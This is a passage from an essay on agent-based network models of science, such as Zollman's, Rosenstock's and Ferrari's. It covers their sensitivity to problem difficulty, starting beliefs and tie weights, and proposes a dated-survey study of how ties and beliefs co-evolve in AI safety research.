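Suppose ε is 0.001, a researcher's credence in the new method is 0.52, and a colleague reports 480 successes in 1,000 trials. The exponent is −40. At full weight, her credence falls to 0.48 and she stops testing. At a weight of 0.25, it falls only to 0.51 and she keeps testing. But a weight of 0.25 could also mean that she reads one in four of the colleague's reports and gives full weight to those she reads. In that case, a quarter of the people in her position would stop. Co-authorship and citation records don't show which interpretation is right.

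Many measured weights aren't shares of a colleague's evidence. In Newman's example, two scientists with three joint papers have a tie of weight 1.83, but a share can't exceed 1. An analyst could convert a weight w into a share with a formula such as 1 − e^(−cw), which stays below 1. With c = 1 the two scientists would share 84% of their evidence, and with c = 0.1 they would share 17%. The value of c would have to come from another source, perhaps a survey that asks co-authors how many of each other's experiments they know about.

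The weights can also depend on what people believe. Ferrari and colleagues simulate "affinity bias", in which agents give more weight to evidence from people whose beliefs are close to their own. Evidence from people who disagree with a researcher then counts for less, even though the researcher might learn the most from them. The weight of a tie also changes as the beliefs of the two people change.

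The model must also specify what passes along each tie. Zollman's agents exchange raw results, but real researchers often exchange predictions or opinions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates agents who each consider two rival theories of combustion. The old phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid gets lighter because it releases a substance, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier. In one experiment, eight agents observed how much gas the solid took up and eight observed its mass, which rose. When the agents told each other only what each theory predicts, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

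The simulated world is tiny, and Hallgren and colleagues designed it to bring out this contrast. Still, the agents kept talking in both cases, and only the content of their messages determined whether they came to agree. A citation to another team's technique may be like the first kind of message, and a forum post saying which research agenda its author would bet on is closer to the second.

### How hard the problem has to be

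The next input is the difficulty of the problem, and Rosenstock and colleagues show how much the results depend on it. They reran Zollman's simulations with success rates for the better method from 0.501 to 0.7, between one and several thousand trials per round, and groups of up to 100 agents. They ran the ring and the complete network at least 10,000 times for each setting.

The table covers groups of ten with 1,000 trials per agent per round. The middle columns are calculations to help interpret the success rates. The third column assumes a conventional test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 0.5.

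| Success rate of the better method | Batches of 1,000 that point the wrong way | Trials a single study would need | Ring's advantage over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | About 2,000,000 | Largest of the three |
| 0.51 | 25% | About 20,000 | Under 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | About 3,000 | None |

The benefit of fewer ties disappears once the better method succeeds 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the other method. Smaller batches of data restore some of the benefit because they mislead more often, while larger groups reduce it. When the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time, 100 agents in a complete network found it in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average. The same number of agents in a ring found it in every run but needed 1,977 rounds on average. If each round is a three-month study, that is five years for the complete network and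 nearly 500 for the ring.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the ring in these simulations, but they did in another model, by Kummerfeld and Zollman. In that model, agents choose the method with the best average so far but sometimes try the other one. With eight agents, the ring did better when they explored 5% of the time, and the complete network did better when they explored 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the problem got easier. A field in which some people always work on unfashionable ideas, because of their funding or their temperament, might therefore gain from more communication.

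No published data seem to show where AI safety problems lie in this range. To place a problem, one would need to know how far apart the rival approaches are, how much evidence a typical study provides, and how many people are testing the same approaches.

Some problems look easy by this standard. If two ways of making a language model refuse harmful requests differ by several percentage points on a test, a team can run thousands of prompts to find out which is better. But the results aren't independent, since they come from one model and one set of prompts. If each pair of results has correlation ρ, n results carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand results carry about as much information as ten independent ones. And if the question is whether a method will still work on much more capable systems, nobody can run even ten real trials yet.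 My guess is that the field has both easy and hard problems, and that the ones people argue about most are near the hard end.

The number of agents depends on what counts as a node. If each of the 100 researchers decides for herself what to work on, the forum version has 100 agents, and removing ties can gain less than one percentage point even at Zollman's level of difficulty. If each lab pools its data and decides as a unit, the same community has five agents, and the Zollman effect is strongest in groups that small.

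### Starting beliefs and the result

If difficulty is set to Zollman's values, some results for the 100 researchers follow without a new simulation. The forum version is the complete network of 100, so everyone finds the better method in 99.12% of runs. Each separate lab is a complete network of 20, which has less data and is presumably no more reliable. If so, all five labs find the better method in at most 0.9912⁵ = 95.7% of runs, so the sparser network does worse on this measure.

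It does better on another measure. Even if each lab had only a 90% chance of keeping the better method, the chance that at least one of the five kept it would be 99.999%. If the labs joined the forum after all five had made up their minds, that lab would keep producing evidence that the other 80 people could see. The diversity would then be transient, as it couldn't be if the labs stayed separate, so the dates of the ties matter as well as their number.

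Zollman's rule for ending a run would also need to change, because it requires all agents to settle on the same method. If three labs settle on one method and two on the other, the run will never end.

These calculations assume that everyone's starting credence is an independent random number between 0 and 1, as in Zollman's simulations. The chance that all 20 people in a lab start below 0.5, so that nobody there tests the new method, is about one in a million. But real labs hire people who like their approach. In the extreme case, everyone in a lab starts with the same opinion, which favours the new method with probability 1/2. If the labs are separate, a lab that starts out against the method never tests it, so all five succeed in at most 1/32 of runs, about 3%. On the forum, labs can see each other's results, so only one needs to start testing, and the chance that at least one does is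 31/32, about 97%. This change in starting beliefs matters far more than the difference between a ring and a complete network.

Initial beliefs are the model input with the least supporting data. Topic maps show what people write about rather than what they believe, and the forums' agreement votes cover only the comments that people chose to vote on.

The analyst can test whether the arrangement of the measured ties matters by running the model again on random networks of the same size and density. For the labs, she would place 950 ties at random among the 100 people, many times. Almost all of these networks are connected, so any permanent disagreement in the measured network comes from the division into labs. Repeating the test with extra ties to represent unrecorded conversations would show whether the result holds despite missing data.

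Citation networks need a more careful comparison because a random swap could make a 2018 paper cite one from 2022. A method described in *Knowledge and Networks* avoids this by swapping the cited papers of two citations only if the citing papers are from the same year and the cited papers are too. If one 2022 paper cites A and another cites B, both from 2018, the program can swap A and B. Every paper keeps its number of references and citations, and the ages of the cited works stay the same.

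### Models that use publication data

Nobody seems to have run Zollman's model on a measured network of AI safety researchers. A few models of other fields use real data, though not in quite this way.

Harnagel's *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) proposes "mid-level" models, which keep the structure of an abstract simulation but take some of its values from empirical work. Its example is a model of research funding that combines data on publications and peer review with an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a possible research approach and its height is how much scientists would learn from it. The data make the funding process more realistic, but the heights are still assumed, as they must be in any model of discoveries that nobody has made yet.

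*Citation Agents*, a model by Christopher Watts and Nigel Gilbert in the CoMSES library of simulations, generates its own co-authorship network instead of starting from a real one. Its simulated authors write papers, choose references and go through peer review while searching a landscape for good solutions. The model reproduces patterns known from bibliometric data, such as the very uneven spread of citations over papers. This is some evidence that its rules for publishing are reasonable, but weaker evidence about its rules for learning, since quite different ways of learning could produce the same citation counts.

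*An agent-based model of citation behavior* (Chacko, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts its simulation from a real network, a citation graph of about 492,000 articles from a field of cell biology. New articles join the graph over 30 simulated years, each citing others according to rules that favour recent, well-cited or high-quality work. For comparison, other runs start from random graphs of the same density.

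The starting graphs were very different despite their equal density. The real one had 60 articles with more than 1,000 citations and the random one had none. Yet Chacko and colleagues found no sign in the final citation counts that starting from the real network made a difference. One reason may be that the real graph began with about 900,000 citations and the final network had about 14.6 million, so the model's rules generated 94% of the final citations. An analyst who started Zollman's model from real ties and then let agents form new ones would have to check whether the new ties greatly outnumbered the real ones.

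The articles in that simulation don't test theories or hold beliefs, so no outcome could count as finding the truth. Together, the three models cover real ties, realistic publishing and the search for good ideas, but none combines a measured exposure network with agents who can be wrong.

### Whether such models can guide a real community

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces this gap to two traditions. From the beginning, sociologists of science tended to check their simulations against data, while philosophers such as Zollman built abstract models to isolate one mechanism at a time. The disagreement is over what we can learn about actual science from the abstract models.

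Rosenstock and colleagues think Zollman's model describes something that might happen in a real community and is therefore a reason to look for it. But they don't know which communities resemble which models, and they are less confident that the effect is common because it vanishes under so many settings. They also point out that stubborn researchers, or requiring more data to reject a theory, could keep a group from giving up too early without limiting anyone's access to good evidence.

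*What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* is more sceptical. It argues that treating the results of such simulations as information about actual inquiry is "unwarranted", and that calling the simulations explanations of how something could possibly happen doesn't solve this problem. It suggests that the models could become useful if their makers tested how robust the results are.

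Frey and Šešelja did some of that testing in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*. They changed the assumptions in Zollman's model about what makes a theory successful, how scientists interact and how they decide which theory to work on, but didn't add publication data. Whether more connections helped or hurt depended heavily on the context.

The model by Ferrari and colleagues, which adds members of the public who learn from the scientists, is another example. When nobody has affinity bias, highly connected scientists make the public less likely to favour the correct theory. When people do have it, a moderately connected network works best, because poorly connected scientists see too little evidence and highly connected ones spread misleading results. Adding scientists strengthens both effects, whereas in the simulations of Rosenstock and colleagues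 the Zollman effect weakens as the group grows. The two studies measure different outcomes, so they needn't contradict each other, but someone seeking advice on a field of a given size would get different answers from them. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* argues more generally that the models' suggestions diverge and that nobody has established which type of inquiry each model represents.

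Laboratory experiments offer some support. In his 2025 survey, Zollman reports that several research teams gave difficult search problems to people in artificial networks and found that limiting information sometimes improved the group's performance by making people try more varied solutions. He adds that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested. An hour-long experiment also can't reproduce careers, funding or years of commitment to an approach.

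The historical evidence is weaker than it once looked. The usual example is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers dropped in the mid-twentieth century and later found to be correct. According to the standard account, they dropped it mainly because a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria. That would be a real case of Zollman's trap, in which one misleading result reaches a whole field. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann re-examined the history and concluded that the case doesn't show harm from too much communication. They add that other examples may be hard to find.

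I find the sceptics' case against using these models to give advice persuasive. A measured network would replace one invented input with a real one, but the agents' learning rule, the difficulty of the problem and the starting beliefs would still be invented. An easier problem can remove the advantage of a sparse network, and agents who explore more can reverse it. A model can still help us work out which observations would count for or against the Zollman effect.

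### Ties that follow beliefs

All the models with fixed networks assume that ties change beliefs. In real communities, people also seek out colleagues who already think as they do. Researchers can't separate these two effects with a network measured at only one moment.

Suppose a field has 100 ties in 2024, and 50 of them join people who favour the same approach. By 2026, 80 out of 100 do. This could happen because 30 of the disagreeing pairs came to agree while everyone kept the same colleagues. It could also happen without anyone changing their mind, if 30 disagreeing pairs stopped working together and 30 new ties formed between people who already agreed. An analyst who sees only the 2026 network can't tell which happened. But new ties between the camps would tend to reduce the diversity of beliefs in the first case and would not change it in the second.

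There is good evidence that people choose whom to cite partly by outlook. *'Many-citedness'* (D'Ippoliti, 2017) found that Italian academic economists were more likely to cite one another if they used similar methods and studied similar topics, but also if they belonged to the same social community or were politically close. Economists seem unlikely to acquire their politics from the economics papers they read, so shared outlook probably causes at least some of these citations. Zollman's survey mentions models in which beliefs and ties change together. In these models, groups often split into camps because people prefer to interact with those who share their beliefs.

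Beliefs and ties can also have a common cause. Two people in one of the five labs may share results and favour the same approach because the same director hired both, in which case they would agree even if they had never spoken.

### A study with dated ties and dated beliefs

Separating these explanations requires knowing who was connected to whom, and who believed what, at several points in time. Researchers could choose one safety problem with two rival approaches and list everyone working on either approach. Every six months, they would ask each person how probable it is that the second approach is better, and whose results that person had learned about since the last survey. Dated papers, posts and replies could fill in connections that people forget, and earlier statements of belief could extend the record to before the first survey.

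Two comparisons then test separately for influence and selection, which can both occur at once. The test for influence follows pairs who disagree in 2024 and counts how many agree by 2026. If 30% of those with a tie agree, compared with 20% of those without, the ties may have changed some minds. The test for selection follows pairs who have no tie in 2024 and counts how many have one by 2026. If 6% of those who agreed in 2024 have formed a tie, compared with 2% of those who disagreed, people are choosing like-minded colleagues.

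The first comparison could still mislead, because people with a tie may have been moving towards the same view anyway. A discouraging result with a known date allows a sharper test. Suppose a team finds that the second approach fails, tells its contacts in March and publishes in June. Of 100 other researchers working on that approach, 40 had a tie to the team before March. If 12 of those 40 (30%) drop the approach before June, compared with 6 of the other 60 (10%), the early news seems to have influenced their decisions.

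The 60 provide a check if some of them, say 20, form a tie with the team only after June. If those 20 also gave up at a rate of 30% before June, their later ties can't have been the reason. More probably, people who doubt the approach tend to end up working with the team. If the 20 gave up at the same 10% as the rest, that explanation is much less plausible. A better check would use ties that arise by chance, such as those created by a fellowship that assigned desks or mentors at random, because they don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

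This would show whether researchers abandon approaches because of news from their contacts, which is the mechanism in the model. It wouldn't show that sparse groups find the truth more often, because one problem gives only one outcome. In Zollman's six-agent simulations, the chance of success ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9. To detect a difference that large with the same conventional test as before, a study would need about 200 problems with sparse networks and 200 with dense ones, all old enough for people to know which approach was right. AI safety has far fewer than that. But Zollman also found that about four times as many agents switched methods after disappointing results in the complete network as in the best sparse one. A study might detect a difference of that size with far fewer problems, and people wouldn't need to know which approach was right.
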